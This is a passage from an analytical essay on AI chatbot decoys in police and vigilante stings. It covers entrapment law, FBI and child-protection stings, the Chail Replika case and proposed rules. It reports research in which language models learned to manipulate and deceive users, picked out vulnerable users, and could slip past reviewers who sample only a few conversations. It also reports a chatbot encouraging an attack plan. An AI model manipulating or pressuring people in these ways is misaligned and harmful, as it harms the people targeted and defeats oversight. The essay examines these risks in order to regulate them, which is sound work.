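These figures are evidence of a serious problem, but they do not measure how many offences the government manufactured. One of the main signs of entrapment is that a defendant had no earlier terrorism offences, which is also true of many people who carry out real attacks. The estimate of genuine threats relies partly on earlier plans or weapons, so it probably misses some people whom informants reached before they had either. The figures could also undercount manufactured offences. A man who immediately accepts an invitation may show few signs of entrapment, even if no real terrorist would have invited him. If an informant influenced a group before its recorded contact with the government began, the group's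 plans would look like evidence of an independent threat.

The journalist Trevor Aaronson made a simpler count, which BuzzFeed News reported in *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. Of 158 people charged after FBI stings, 49 had joined plots that an agent provocateur had instigated. The other 109 were not necessarily terrorists before the sting, because an agent can also turn a suspect's idle talk into an offence by supplying a target, a weapon and encouragement.

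Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, went further in 2014, concluding that FBI stings had "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals" by facilitating or inventing their willingness to act (quoted in Norris, 2019). Its researchers studied 27 federal cases in depth and interviewed defendants, relatives, lawyers and officials. Such case studies can show in detail how an informant built a plot. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because the most troubling cases attract the most attention and defendants have good reason to deny earlier intentions.

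Evidence of earlier extremism can also make a manufactured offence look like a detected one. Aziz (2023) assembled 646 terrorism-related cases that federal authorities brought against Muslims between 2001 and 2021. She criticises treating defendants' old social media posts as proof of predisposition in stings where an informant or undercover agent developed and led the plot. In the invented example, treating offensive posts as proof of active offending would count some of the 515 with the 80 without revealing any additional offences.

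Chiao compares two Canadian cases that show what better evidence looks like. In one, Abdelhaleem, a defendant in a Toronto bomb plot, contacted an undercover informant and asked for help getting materials for truck bombs. He discussed how to profit from the attack, and ordered and paid for several tonnes of a chemical. The court rejected his entrapment claim.

In the other case, Nuttall and his partner had problems with drugs or alcohol and had recently been homeless. Nuttall talked about seizing a nuclear submarine, but the undercover officer steered him towards pressure-cooker bombs. The officer also suggested targets and timing, and discouraged him from more moderate religious views. British Columbia's Court of Appeal agreed that police had "manufactured the crime". Both cases would have counted as foiled bombings in a tally of arrests.

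The plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, is harder to classify. Gibson reports that the government used at least 12 informants. One became the group's second-in-command, trained its members to use firearms and pressed its leader to advance the plan. But members bought an 800,000-volt taser and tested a bomb containing shrapnel. Juries convicted some of the men and acquitted others. The government's involvement is strong evidence that the plot would have developed differently without informants, but not that every member would have done nothing.

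### Officers posing as children

Research on online child-protection stings is much more favourable to them. Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor (2005), in *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders*, used a national survey of arrests for internet sex crimes against minors in the year from July 2000. Investigations in which officers posed as minors accounted for 25% of the arrests. The officers' personas were similar in age and gender to real victims, which is some evidence that the stings resembled situations in which children face danger.

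Mitchell and colleagues also found that many defendants pleaded guilty, courts and prosecutors dropped few cases, and entrapment defences failed. They concluded that stings sometimes allow police to intervene before anyone harms a child. That is plausible, but guilty pleas mainly show that police had good evidence of what the defendants did in the sting. Some people with a reasonable entrapment claim may plead guilty. Colquitt notes that raising the defence can require a defendant to admit the act, which undermines any other defence.

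A later survey had the same limitation. *Investigators using the Internet to apprehend sex offenders* (Mitchell, Wolak and colleagues, 2012) drew on telephone interviews with police about 544 undercover cases that ended in arrest in 2006. Officers had posed as minors in 76% of them. Because the sample included only arrests, it left out anyone who stopped replying when the persona gave an age. The researchers also relied on police accounts, and an officer who had pressed a reluctant man to meet might not remember or mention it.

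Arrests from online undercover operations also rose quickly, from an estimated 826 nationwide in 2000 to 3,137 in 2006 (Mitchell, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2010). Arrests by federally funded task forces rose by 988%. The researchers suggest that new technology and training had made police more effective. But arrests would also have risen if officers had contacted more people or made more tempting offers. In the invented example, persuasion alone increases reports more than sevenfold while the number of active offenders stays the same.

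Supporters of these stings can fairly reply that police should not have to wait until a child is harmed. The Appeal reports that in 2002 a 38-year-old man kidnapped Alicia Kozakiewicz, a 13-year-old from Pittsburgh, after posing as a teenage boy in months of online chats with her. A decoy might have caught him without putting a child at risk.

Another argument for the stings is that some of the men they catch have already abused children. If a search finds images that a man made two years earlier, or a child describes earlier abuse, the decoy cannot have caused that abuse. Children often tell nobody, so the share of arrested men with known earlier victims would be a minimum estimate of how many were active offenders. Police publicise the confirmed abusers, but a few such cases do not show that the other men caught in the same operation were abusers too.

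Critics can make a similar mistake in the opposite direction by inferring from a suspect's youth that the sting created his offence. Reason's *To Catch a Non-Predator, Try Entrapment* describes Florida stings in which most of the men arrested were teenagers or in their twenties and did not seem to pose a risk to children. It says they were looking for girls about their own age and that many judges threw the cases out. If officers changed a persona's age partway through a chat with such a man, they may well have created the offence. But youth alone is weak evidence of this, because young adults also exploit children.

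### Whether arrests deter real offenders

Some defenders of stings argue that even a manufactured offence can prevent real ones, because other offenders hear about the arrest and stop. McAdams tests this idea with an imaginary group of 100 offenders. Police catch ten of them a year by ordinary methods, and stings produce six more arrests. If all six people arrested in stings belong to the group, an offender's chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 16%. If only three do, it rises to 13%, and if none do, it stays at 10%.

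Offenders may not know which of the people arrested were already offending, so a headline about six arrests could frighten them more than it should. McAdams replies that they could just as easily dismiss real offenders as naive people police tricked, especially since people tend to be optimistic about their own chances. He makes an exception for the first sting of its kind, which may deter offenders whoever it catches, because it reveals that police have started using the tactic.

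McAdams considers only the deterrent effect of arrests, but decoys may also deter people by being present. If buyers of stolen bicycles know that any seller might be a decoy, they have to be wary of all sellers. AI would let police create this doubt throughout a market cheaply. Passive decoys could do so without talking anyone into an offence, so this kind of deterrence is no reason to use persuasive ones.

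There is little evidence that stings reduce crime for long. In a 2007 guide for police forces, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Graeme Newman warns that stings produce arrests and publicity more reliably than lasting reductions in crime. Some stings may even increase crime. McAdams notes that police who spend months running a fake shop that buys stolen goods may encourage thefts from people they never identify.

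Crime statistics can hide this harm. Suppose police run a shop that buys stolen goods and record an offence each time someone sells to it. Recorded crime will rise while the shop is open and fall when it closes, even if the number of other thefts has not changed. Researchers who compared the two periods could wrongly conclude that the sting reduced crime, when the fall came largely from the police no longer offering to buy stolen goods.

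## Responsibility when no person chose the words

An undercover officer who responds to a target's refusal with a hard-luck story has chosen to do so. The operator of an AI decoy may have given it only a name, a hobby and a goal, and may first see the hard-luck story in the transcript. If the story persuades the target to buy a stolen bicycle, the target has faced the same pressure as he would have from the officer, but it is less clear who induced the offence.

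### How a model comes to put pressure on people

The simplest cause is a goal that leaves the method open. Suppose police tell Kit to "obtain evidence that Daniel buys stolen bicycles". Proof of an earlier purchase would meet that goal, but Daniel may never have made one. Kit can also meet it by talking him into a new purchase. The instruction doesn't ask Kit to pressure Daniel, but Kit might do so anyway. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model with a covert goal and no instructions to manipulate still used manipulative tactics in some of its replies.

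Training can have the same effect. Williams and Carroll (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was good feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, although nobody had asked them to. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

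A decoy trained on the number of reports would have a similar reward, because a suspect who gives in produces a report much as a flattered user produces a thumbs-up. The comparison is imperfect because the users were simulated, the models date from 2024, and someone easily flattered into a good rating may still refuse to commit a crime. But newer models are probably better at recognising susceptible people, and a reward based on reports would still favour approaching those people.

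Targeting of this kind is hard to notice. If 2% of a decoy's conversations involve pressure and a reviewer reads 50 at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the reviewer will see none of it. Reading only the conversations that ended in a report would help, since pressure is likely to be more common there.

An operator can get the same result without training anything by trying twenty sets of instructions and keeping the one that produces the most reports. In the earlier invented example, this method would pick the persuasive decoy over the passive one. The operator might never read a message and could honestly say that nobody had told the decoy to persuade anyone.

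Human informants respond to rewards too. The European Court of Human Rights' *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020) describes an informant whom the Berlin police sent to investigate N.A., a café owner suspected of dealing heroin. The police paid the informant by the day, plus a bonus based on the quantity of drugs seized, and told him to remain passive. He pressed N.A. for about a year and a half, partly in breach of those instructions, and kept telling his supervisors that N.A. was eager. The German trial court could not rule out that the bonus had led him to induce the crime.

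Long conversations can also drift without any reward. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier messages affect its later ones. If Kit sympathises with Daniel about his lost job, Daniel may complain more, and Kit may then suggest ways to make money. Kit might eventually offer him a stolen bicycle, even if each message seems a natural response to the one before.

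### A decoy meant only to listen

The philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, restate a definition of entrapment that they first published in 2018. It has five conditions:

1. A law enforcement agent, or someone deputising for one, plans that the target perform an act.
2. The act is of a criminal type.
3. By soliciting, persuading or inciting the target, the agent procures the act.
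4. The agent wants it to be possible to link the act to the target, through evidence or through testimony such as a confession.
5. In procuring the act, the agent intends that someone should be able to prosecute or expose the target for it.

Procuring an act means influencing the target's will through what the agent communicates. Police who leave a handbag in a bus terminal therefore do not entrap the person who takes it. Simply asking someone to sell drugs can count as entrapment, so this definition is much broader than the legal finding of entrapment. It is deliberately broad because it leaves open whether the agent did anything wrong and whether the target is to blame.

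The last two conditions separate entrapment from ordinary collusion. A corrupt officer who talks a colleague into joining an extortion racket has procured a crime but does not want it discovered.

Now suppose Kit's operator wants only to listen, and instructs Kit to chat with members of the bicycle site and report any mention of theft. The conversation with Daniel drifts, and Kit offers him a stolen bicycle and pleads with him until he buys it. The operator did not plan for Daniel to buy anything, so the first condition fails. The operator wanted evidence only of what members were already doing, so the last two conditions, which concern an act that the agent procures, also fail. On this definition, the operator did not entrap Daniel.

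One could reply that Kit is the operator's deputy and that Kit planned the sale. Some models write out a plan before they answer, and such a plan would be evidence for this view. A court would still have to decide whether the operator is responsible for a plan that nobody at the police station had seen.

Intention also comes in degrees. An operator who knows that Daniel has no history of buying stolen goods and demands evidence against him by Friday has come close to planning a new offence. It is harder to say how much an operator intended if they never considered how Kit would get its evidence.

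For Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, it is enough that the agent actually influenced the target's will, whether or not the target would have offended anyway. Entrapment in their sense can therefore occur without manufacture, and vice versa.

| | Daniel would have offended anyway | Daniel would not have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Operator planned the purchase | Entrapped, but not manufactured | Entrapped and manufactured |
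| Operator meant only to listen | Neither | Manufactured, but not entrapped |

### Whose words they are

One answer to the listening case treats the model as a tool and its words as the operator's. Entrapment law gives this view some support. The Seventh Circuit's definition of inducement in *Mayfield* concerns what government agents did and the risk it created, and does not require anyone to have intended that risk. In *Akbay*, the German courts and the European Court of Human Rights all treated the informant's pressure as the state's, even though some of it broke his orders.

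The European court defines incitement partly by its purpose, which is to obtain evidence and bring a prosecution. The police force deployed Kit to collect evidence, though it could argue that nobody chose Kit's pleading for that purpose. *Akbay* weakens that argument, because the informant in that case also chose his own words.

Treating the model as a tool works badly when the suspect controls it. Daniel might guess that Kit is a chatbot, tell it to beg him to buy the bicycle, and then buy the bicycle and claim that Kit had begged him. A court should be able to disregard pressure that a suspect deliberately produced, and could usually tell from the transcript who started it.

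Another approach holds the operator responsible only for risks it should have foreseen. This is fairer to a force that tested its decoy thoroughly and met a failure nobody could have predicted, but less fair to Daniel, who faced the same pleading whether or not the operator had tested it. He would also need the operator's records to show what the operator knew. In practice, few operators could credibly claim to be surprised, since published experiments have already shown that models with a covert goal sometimes manipulate people.

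The remaining possibility is that nobody entrapped Daniel, even though the offence was manufactured. If entrapment requires a plan, this describes the listening case accurately. But on its own, this view would let the state convict him by using a decoy that no one had properly instructed, and an operator would be safer the less it specified.

These answers fit different decisions. When a court decides whether the state may rely on the decoy's evidence, it should treat the words as the operator's, because the result is that the state loses a conviction, not that someone goes to prison for a sentence they did not write. Foreseeability is a better test for disciplining an officer or suing a company, because those decisions involve blame. Someone who only wants to know whether Daniel was trading in stolen bicycles before he met Kit can discount the report because of the pleading, without blaming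 anyone.

### Private operators

If temptation makes people less responsible for what they do, it should not matter who employs the tempter. In *The Government Beguiled Me*, Yaffe calls this the problem of private entrapment and considers it one of the strongest obstacles to justifying the entrapment defence. The problem is most serious for American law, which acquits an entrapped defendant. English courts can avoid it because they stop a prosecution over the state's conduct and need not find the defendant any less guilty.

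In *R v TL* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied that reasoning to a civilian sting. The leader of a group called Predator Hunters joined a chatroom as "Bexie". The app would not accept anyone under 18, so he registered her as 18, but the profile text gave her age as 14. Someone using L's phone proposed sex and, after "Bexie" repeated that she was 14, arranged for her to come to L's flat. The group tipped off the police and went there, and the police arrested L. His defence was that his girlfriend had sent the messages, which she denied.

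The trial judge stopped the case. He thought that a group behaving like an internet police force should follow the same rules as the police, and that this one had lacked reasonable suspicion about the chatroom. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a new trial. It explained that courts stop prosecutions for entrapment because they refuse to approve serious wrongdoing by the state, and that here the state had done nothing wrong. A private citizen's misconduct could justify stopping a prosecution only if it was so gross that relying on the evidence would compromise the court's integrity. The court knew of no reported case in which that argument had succeeded.

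L would probably have lost under the police standard as well. The court suggested first asking whether the same conduct by a police officer would justify a stay, and concluded that it would not. The phone's user had "made all the running", while the group's leader had avoided encouraging him. *TL* is therefore weak evidence of how English courts would treat a private decoy that pestered people, since the judges gave pestering as an example of real incitement.

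There is a good argument for bringing the two standards closer together. When a charity supplies the evidence, the state still decides whether to prosecute, and it can read the transcript first. If the transcript shows a decoy wearing someone down, prosecutors who use it are knowingly relying on a manufactured offence. Although the state did not cause the offence, the defendant would face the same punishment as if it had.

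The private standard is even harder to meet when a model improvises the messages. "Gross misconduct" suggests that somebody behaved very badly, and a charity could say that its volunteers never wrote or approved the messages. Other law could still apply, because in some countries a person who persuades someone else to commit a crime may be guilty of an offence. The prosecution would again have to show what the operator intended.

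Civilian stings are common in the United States. *How vigilante predator catchers are infiltrating the criminal justice system* (Anchorage Daily News, 2022) cites a Washington Post analysis that counted at least 160 groups active over three years. One YouTube channel that followed them had counted more than 920 amateur stings in 2022. By November 2026, Watford was reporting that dozens of groups across the country were posing as children, arranging meetings and livestreaming them.

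Officials have responded in different ways. *To catch a conflict* (Kelley, 2026) reports that police in Longmont, Colorado, condemned a well-known group that travelled there to livestream a "predator catch" in June 2026. In *Caught on camera, but not charged* (Goulding and Divin, 2026), police and prosecutors in the Houston area said that evidence from such groups often fails to meet the legal standards for a prosecution. But the sheriff's office in Harford County, Maryland, ran several operations of its own that featured on the streaming show *Takedown with Chris Hansen*. In 2022 one predator hunter said, "Almost every detective wants to work with us."

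That remark matters legally because entrapment law applies once a private group becomes an agent of the police. In *TL*, the trial judge found no evidence that Predator Hunters had acted for the police, who later told its leader that they did not condone the group's activities. A charity whose AI decoy sent weekly reports to a detective, and changed its targets at the detective's request, would be much closer to working for the state.

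Publicity is also a reward, even for a group that receives no money from the police. A livestream needs someone to turn up, so a group that chose its decoy's instructions to attract viewers would favour a persistent decoy, as would a police force that chose them to increase arrests. Online exposure can also seriously harm someone prosecutors never charge.

### When a vendor runs the persona

Police who pay a company such as Massive Blue for a persona should find it hard to argue that the company is a private citizen. The European Court of Human Rights treats incitement as police incitement whether it comes from officers or from "persons acting on their instructions". Potts, the informant in *Mayfield*, was not a police officer. A vendor that runs conversations under a police contract seems at least as close to the state as an informant.

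The case is harder when a company runs personas on its own initiative and sells the leads to any interested department. No officer has instructed it, so it may fall outside the European wording. But payment for leads would give it much the same incentive as the bonus in *Akbay*. A court should count that payment as state involvement, at least when police know how the company gets its leads. Even a vendor on a flat fee wants to show results when its contract comes up for renewal.

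*Akbay* is also the leading example of indirect incitement, where police pressure reaches someone who never met the agent. The informant had told N.A. that a dock worker, who was actually an undercover officer, could get drugs past customs at the port of Bremerhaven. N.A. had no cocaine supplier and for months failed to find one, as the authorities knew. Eventually he happened to meet an acquaintance of his friend Soytürk in the Netherlands, whose contacts could supply the drug, and almost 100 kilograms of cocaine arrived in August 2011. Another friend, Usul, came to collect it from a flat and drive it to Berlin.

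To decide whether police had incited the friends as well, the court considered whether police could foresee that N.A. would involve others, whether police conduct had determined what those people did, and whether the national courts had treated them as accomplices. It found that police had incited Soytürk, who joined because the route through the port seemed safe. It found that they had not incited Usul, because police had no part in the drive to Berlin and he had taken the opportunity to earn some money.

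The distinction between the two friends is narrow, since Usul also said that the safe route had persuaded him, but it would still be useful for AI decoys. Suppose Kit promises Daniel a lock-up garage that police never check, and Daniel uses that promise to recruit his cousin to store stolen bicycles there. Kit's words have reached the cousin through Daniel, and any operator could foresee that Daniel might need help. If the cousin only drives a van for £50 and has never heard of the garage, Kit has had little influence on him. A decoy that talks to thousands of people could affect many others through them, none of whom would appear in its transcripts.

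The German courts had responded to the incitement by shortening the sentences. N.A. received four years and five months instead of at least ten years. The European court held that this was not enough, and that the trial court should have excluded the evidence, including the two men's confessions, or done something with a similar effect. The informant had given his supervisors a misleading account and did not testify, so N.A. and Soytürk had to confess to reveal how he had pressed them.

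A complete transcript would have spared them that choice. If a vendor withholds part of its transcript or its instructions as a trade secret, a defendant is in the same position, with only the operator's summary to dispute.

### Encouragement without a sting

A chatbot can encourage a serious crime even when nobody is using it to gather evidence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app for talking to artificial partners. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

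When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot answered, "I'm impressed", according to Vice's report from the hearing, *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen with Crossbow Encouraged by AI Chatbot*. Three days before his arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot told him that this would be all right.

In *R v Chail*, Mr Justice Hilliard (2023) found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, so the idea did not come from the chatbot. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. A psychiatrist who treated him thought that his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought that the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Both opinions are cautious, and neither implies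 that he would have abandoned the plan without the chatbot.

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi's definition does not cover this case, since nobody at Replika planned an attack or hoped to expose Chail. If the same messages had come from a police persona, an American court would probably still have found him predisposed, because he had bought the crossbow before the first message. But the encouragement would have made it harder to tell whether he would have acted on his plan that Christmas without it.

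The case is a warning for operators who think a decoy is safe if they leave evidence-gathering out of its instructions. A companion app needs to be warm and agreeable to keep people talking, and so does a decoy meant only to listen. Agreeing with someone who describes an attack may encourage it, whatever the purpose of the conversation.

The chatbot may also have helped to stop the attack. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked out to the officers. He had good reason to say he had changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted that he had remembered the remark and abandoned the plan. Training a decoy to produce more reports would tend to remove remarks like that one, because a suspect who changes his mind produces no report.

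## Rules for building and supervising AI decoys

Existing rules on undercover work mostly assume that a person writes the messages, but they still address many of the ways an AI decoy could go wrong. Police could apply several of these rules to chatbots without waiting for new law.

### The FBI's undercover guidelines

The U.S. Department of Justice governs the FBI's undercover work through *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*. Under the version that Attorney General John Ashcroft signed in 2002, agents may offer someone an inducement to commit a crime only if the official approving the operation is satisfied on four points:

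1. People who might take part can reasonably tell that the activity is illegal.
2. The inducement is justifiable for that kind of crime.
3. The offer is reasonably likely to reveal illegal activity.
4. There are signs that the person has committed or is likely to commit a similar crime, or agents have arranged the opportunity so that it should attract people who are predisposed.

Only the FBI Director can waive the fourth requirement, by finding in writing that the operation is necessary to protect life or prevent other serious harm. Agents may start a criminal plan only under these conditions. If they learn that a suspect intends violence, they must try to discourage it.

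Some operations also need review by a committee of FBI staff and Justice Department lawyers. These operations include investigations of political and religious organisations, and those that supply something the crime requires and the suspect could not reasonably get elsewhere. The missiles that agents sold to Hemant Lakhani are an example of such an item.

The guidelines may not cover an AI persona, because they define undercover activity as work by an employee with a false identity, and a language model is not an employee. An agent who ran a persona would probably still count as using a false identity, but a vendor's staff might not. The guidelines also do not bind a sheriff's office that buys a persona for its own cases.

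The guidelines generally define an undercover operation as more than three contacts with a suspect, a measure of size that works poorly for software. The *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992) counted any contact, while the 2002 version counts only "substantive" ones and can treat many online messages as a single contact. A chatbot could therefore exchange hundreds of messages with someone in one evening and have them counted as one contact.

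Detailed approval rules seem workable. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), the Justice Department's inspector general found comparatively few breaches of the undercover guidelines but many problems with the FBI's handling of informants. That difference is a good reason not to let police classify an AI persona as an informant.

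### Whether a chatbot can be a covert human source

British police follow the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), which covers informants and undercover officers. Under the code, a person is a source if they form or maintain a relationship for the covert purpose of obtaining information. Police apply for authorisation in writing and explain why the deployment is necessary and proportionate. They must make reasonable efforts to include information that weakens their case. The officer who decides on the application should be independent of the investigation where possible.

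The officer who sets up a chatbot is probably a source, although on a literal reading the chatbot itself cannot be one because it is not a person. Under the code, police are likely to need an authorisation when they task someone to use an internet profile to build a relationship with a suspect, and a chatbot is arguably just the officer's way of using the profile. This reading also fits the privacy concerns behind the code. The Home Office explains that covertly manipulating a relationship can interfere with someone's private life even if police learn nothing private, and that is true whether an officer or a model writes the messages.

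The code still has gaps. An authorisation must identify each person who shares an online persona, but the code has no equivalent requirement for a model that writes some of the messages. An officer who makes a single test purchase on an auction site, without writing privately to the seller, needs no authorisation as a source, but software could make thousands of such purchases. According to the code, acting without an authorisation is also not automatically unlawful. The Home Office should amend the code to cover software that forms relationships on behalf of police.

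Private decoys are mostly outside this system. In *R v Walters and R v Ali* (2017), a citizen obtained the evidence by using a false persona on a dating website without prior police authority. But the code advises police to consider an authorisation if they know that someone is cultivating a relationship to gather evidence and they intend to use it. A charity that regularly gave police its chatbot's conversations could therefore come under the code.

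### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates software regardless of who uses it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the dates that changed. Four parts of the Act matter most for decoys.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
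| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk police systems | 2 December 2027 |

The first ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This comes close to describing a manufactured offence, and the ban has no exception for police. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, so a decoy that pleaded with a hundred people might not break the law if they all refused. If someone gave in and went to prison, police could argue that the harm came from a lawful sentence and not from the decoy, though this argument would be weak if the decoy had caused the offence.

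The high-risk duties, which include logging and human oversight, may not cover a decoy's conversations with suspects. Springlex (2024), an online copy of the Act, lists police systems that work like polygraphs, judge the reliability of evidence or assess someone's risk of offending. Software that scores people to decide whom to approach could fall under the last category. According to the European Commission, the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose little risk does not apply to systems that profile people. A product such as Overwatch might therefore face strict duties when it searches for suspects but not when it talks to them, even though the conversations need logging and oversight at least as much.

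Police decoys do not have to reveal that they are software if the law authorises their use for detecting or investigating crime. The EU AI Act exempts such systems from its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, "subject to appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains that the exemption lets these systems conceal what they are. A charity's chatbot probably does not qualify unless a law authorises it, so an organisation such as Terre des Hommes could probably no longer use a secret chatbot like Sweetie 2.0 in the EU on its own initiative.

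The ban on generating child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex covers sexual material, so an ordinary AI portrait of a teenager, like the one in the Livonia sting, would fall outside it. Police could not use AI to make sexual images to convince a suspect unless national law gave them a defence.

### Eleven candidate rules

None of these texts covers everything that can go wrong with an AI decoy. The table lists the rules that would fill the gaps and the legal status of each. The rules marked as inferences are drawn from the cases and experiments, and nobody has tried them as binding rules for AI decoys.

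| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Record the grounds for suspicion before the first message | Canadian law requires suspicion before an offer; requiring it earlier extends a published proposal |
| Get independent authorisation | Existing UK practice for human sources; an inference for software |
| Let the suspect raise the offence first | Inference; FBI policy has a looser version |
| Use no affection, pity or outsized reward | Courts already count these as signs of inducement; a complete ban is an inference |
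| Stop at a refusal | A renewed offer already counts against the state in Europe; a strict stop is an inference |
| Have a person approve every proposal | Inference |
| Never train or rank a decoy on its reports | Inference |
| Limit speed, length and duration | Inference, with weak evidence |
| Compare the decoy with a neutral script before use | Inference from published research methods |
| Give the defence the logs, instructions and model version | European courts require access to relevant evidence; the detailed list is an inference |
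| Publish approaches, refusals and reports | Inference; the UK publishes counts of authorisations |

### Before the first message

Before a decoy writes to anyone, its operator should record specific, checkable facts suggesting that the person or place is involved in crime. A timestamp on that record would prevent police from basing their suspicion afterwards on what the suspect said. The rule in *Ahmad* lets officers develop suspicion during a conversation. If software conducts the conversations, that rule could justify questioning 100,000 people. The British Columbia civil liberties group's proposal to require suspicion before police enter some online forums is therefore more persuasive for AI decoys than for human officers.

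EU law already makes a similar distinction between facts and scores. The AI Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit an offence based solely on their profile or personality. According to Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An operator could use such software to sort its evidence but not as a substitute for that evidence.

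Suspicion about the place where it is posted should be enough to justify a public advertisement that offers nothing illegal. The decoy sends no uninvited messages, and people who answer an ordinary advertisement, such as one for a used bicycle, have not yet had an opportunity to offend.

Someone outside the investigation should then authorise the operation. The European Court of Human Rights prefers a judge, and local councils in England and Wales already need a magistrate's approval before using a covert source. A judge could cope with the workload because one authorisation would cover a whole operation.

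The authorisation should describe what the decoy will do. In a 2019 report, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert work in the UK, recommended that online authorisations relate to the planned activity and not to the persona. This matters even more for software, because new instructions can turn a persona that asks about prices into one that proposes robberies, without changing its name or picture. The authorisation should therefore specify the offence, the offer, the model, the instructions and the largest number of people the decoy may contact. Changing any of these should require new approval.

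### During the conversation

A decoy should normally wait for the suspect to raise the offence. Experiments and court cases suggest that some people who would never have brought up a crime will agree to one if someone else proposes it, and waiting avoids most of these cases. The rule must also cover leading questions. If the decoy asks whether the suspect would buy a bicycle without papers, the suspect's answer does not count as raising the offence. An advertisement that the suspect posted earlier should count, since the decoy had no part in it.

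This rule is too strict for some crimes. An official who takes bribes may never mention them to a stranger. There should be an exception when police have strong evidence about a particular person, but it should allow only one plain offer on the usual terms. Suspicion about a website, or a high risk score, should not be enough.

The FBI's requirement that people can tell the activity is illegal is also worth adopting. A decoy posing as a child should state its age clearly before the conversation turns sexual and never change it. The York Region officers in *Ramelson* revealed the persona's age only after agreeing on a sale.

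Decoys should not use affection, pity or outsized rewards to persuade targets, even where a court might tolerate it. The U.S. Department of Justice, summarizing entrapment law, describes an extraordinary promise as one that would "blind the ordinary person to his legal duties" (U.S. Department of Justice), but much smaller promises can still attract people who were not offending. An officer should set the price in advance, based on evidence of what real criminals charge. The decoy should have no access to information about the target's debts or family troubles, because it could tailor its offer to them without ever mentioning them.

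Banning all warmth would be unrealistic, since a decoy that ignores someone's bad news will seem strange. It can offer sympathy when a man says he has lost his job, but it should not return to the subject or connect it with the offer. A decoy should also never praise a plan to hurt someone. The FBI's duty to discourage violence should apply to software, even if police lose the chance to make an arrest. A decoy with this duty would have had to argue against Jaswant Singh Chail's plan, which his companion app encouraged.

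After a clear refusal, the decoy should make no more offers. In *Solomon*, the detective carried on through seven refusals. Unlike a single detective, an operator of AI decoys can get around a limit on each persona by having another one make the same offer the next day, so a refusal should bind all of the operator's personas. This requires a register of people who refused. Because the register creates a privacy risk, the operator should store only account identifiers and delete them when the operation ends.

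If a suspect asks "How do I know you're not police?", the decoy may answer once, because the question is not a refusal. If the suspect stops replying, the decoy should end the approach. It can resume the conversation if the suspect later returns unprompted and asks about the offer.

A decoy should not send a message that proposes an offence, states its terms or arranges a meeting until an officer has approved it. LURE's researchers reviewed every message, which limited them to about 50 conversations. Reviewing only these messages would be much quicker. The officer must still read the whole conversation, because what looks like a simple offer may follow weeks of encouragement. At ten minutes each, an officer could read about 45 conversations in a working day.

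Approval can easily become a formality. If an officer accepts 499 proposals out of 500, the decoy may be working well or the officer may have stopped reading. Supervisors could check which by occasionally inserting a proposal that breaks the rules. Even if officers sometimes miss problems, requiring their approval would give a court a named person who chose to make the offer and can explain why.

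### Training and design

Operators should never reward a decoy in training for the number of reports it produces, or use that number to choose between versions. Models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate people, and rewarding a decoy for reports could have the same effect.

The same incentive can affect the people who run the decoy. When the FBI asks to extend an undercover operation that needs headquarters approval, the guidelines require it to describe the results or explain why there are none. This is sensible if "results" include evidence that a suspect is not involved in crime, but if they mean only arrests, officers whose decoy has correctly found nobody will have a reason to make it more persistent. Contracts should likewise not pay vendors for each lead or arrest.

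Operators can improve a decoy by rewarding it for following its rules, for stopping when someone refuses and for seeming believable to testers. A persona can become more convincing by building a closer friendship, so testers should judge whether it sounds like an ordinary buyer or seller, not how much they like it.

Limits on how fast and how much a decoy writes are easy to apply but deserve less confidence. Slowing an AI to human speed removed its advantage over expert debaters, but that experiment measured only opinions. Operators should adopt such limits as a precaution but should not assume a decoy is safe because it writes slowly.

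A limit on how long a decoy may talk to someone before making an offer is probably more useful. It would leave less time for a friendship to form and keep any acceptance close to the start of the conversation, where it is better evidence of predisposition. No experiment shows where the limit should be. Five days and 30 messages would be enough for most plain offers, and an operator who wanted longer could explain why to whoever authorises the operation.

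### Testing a decoy against a neutral script

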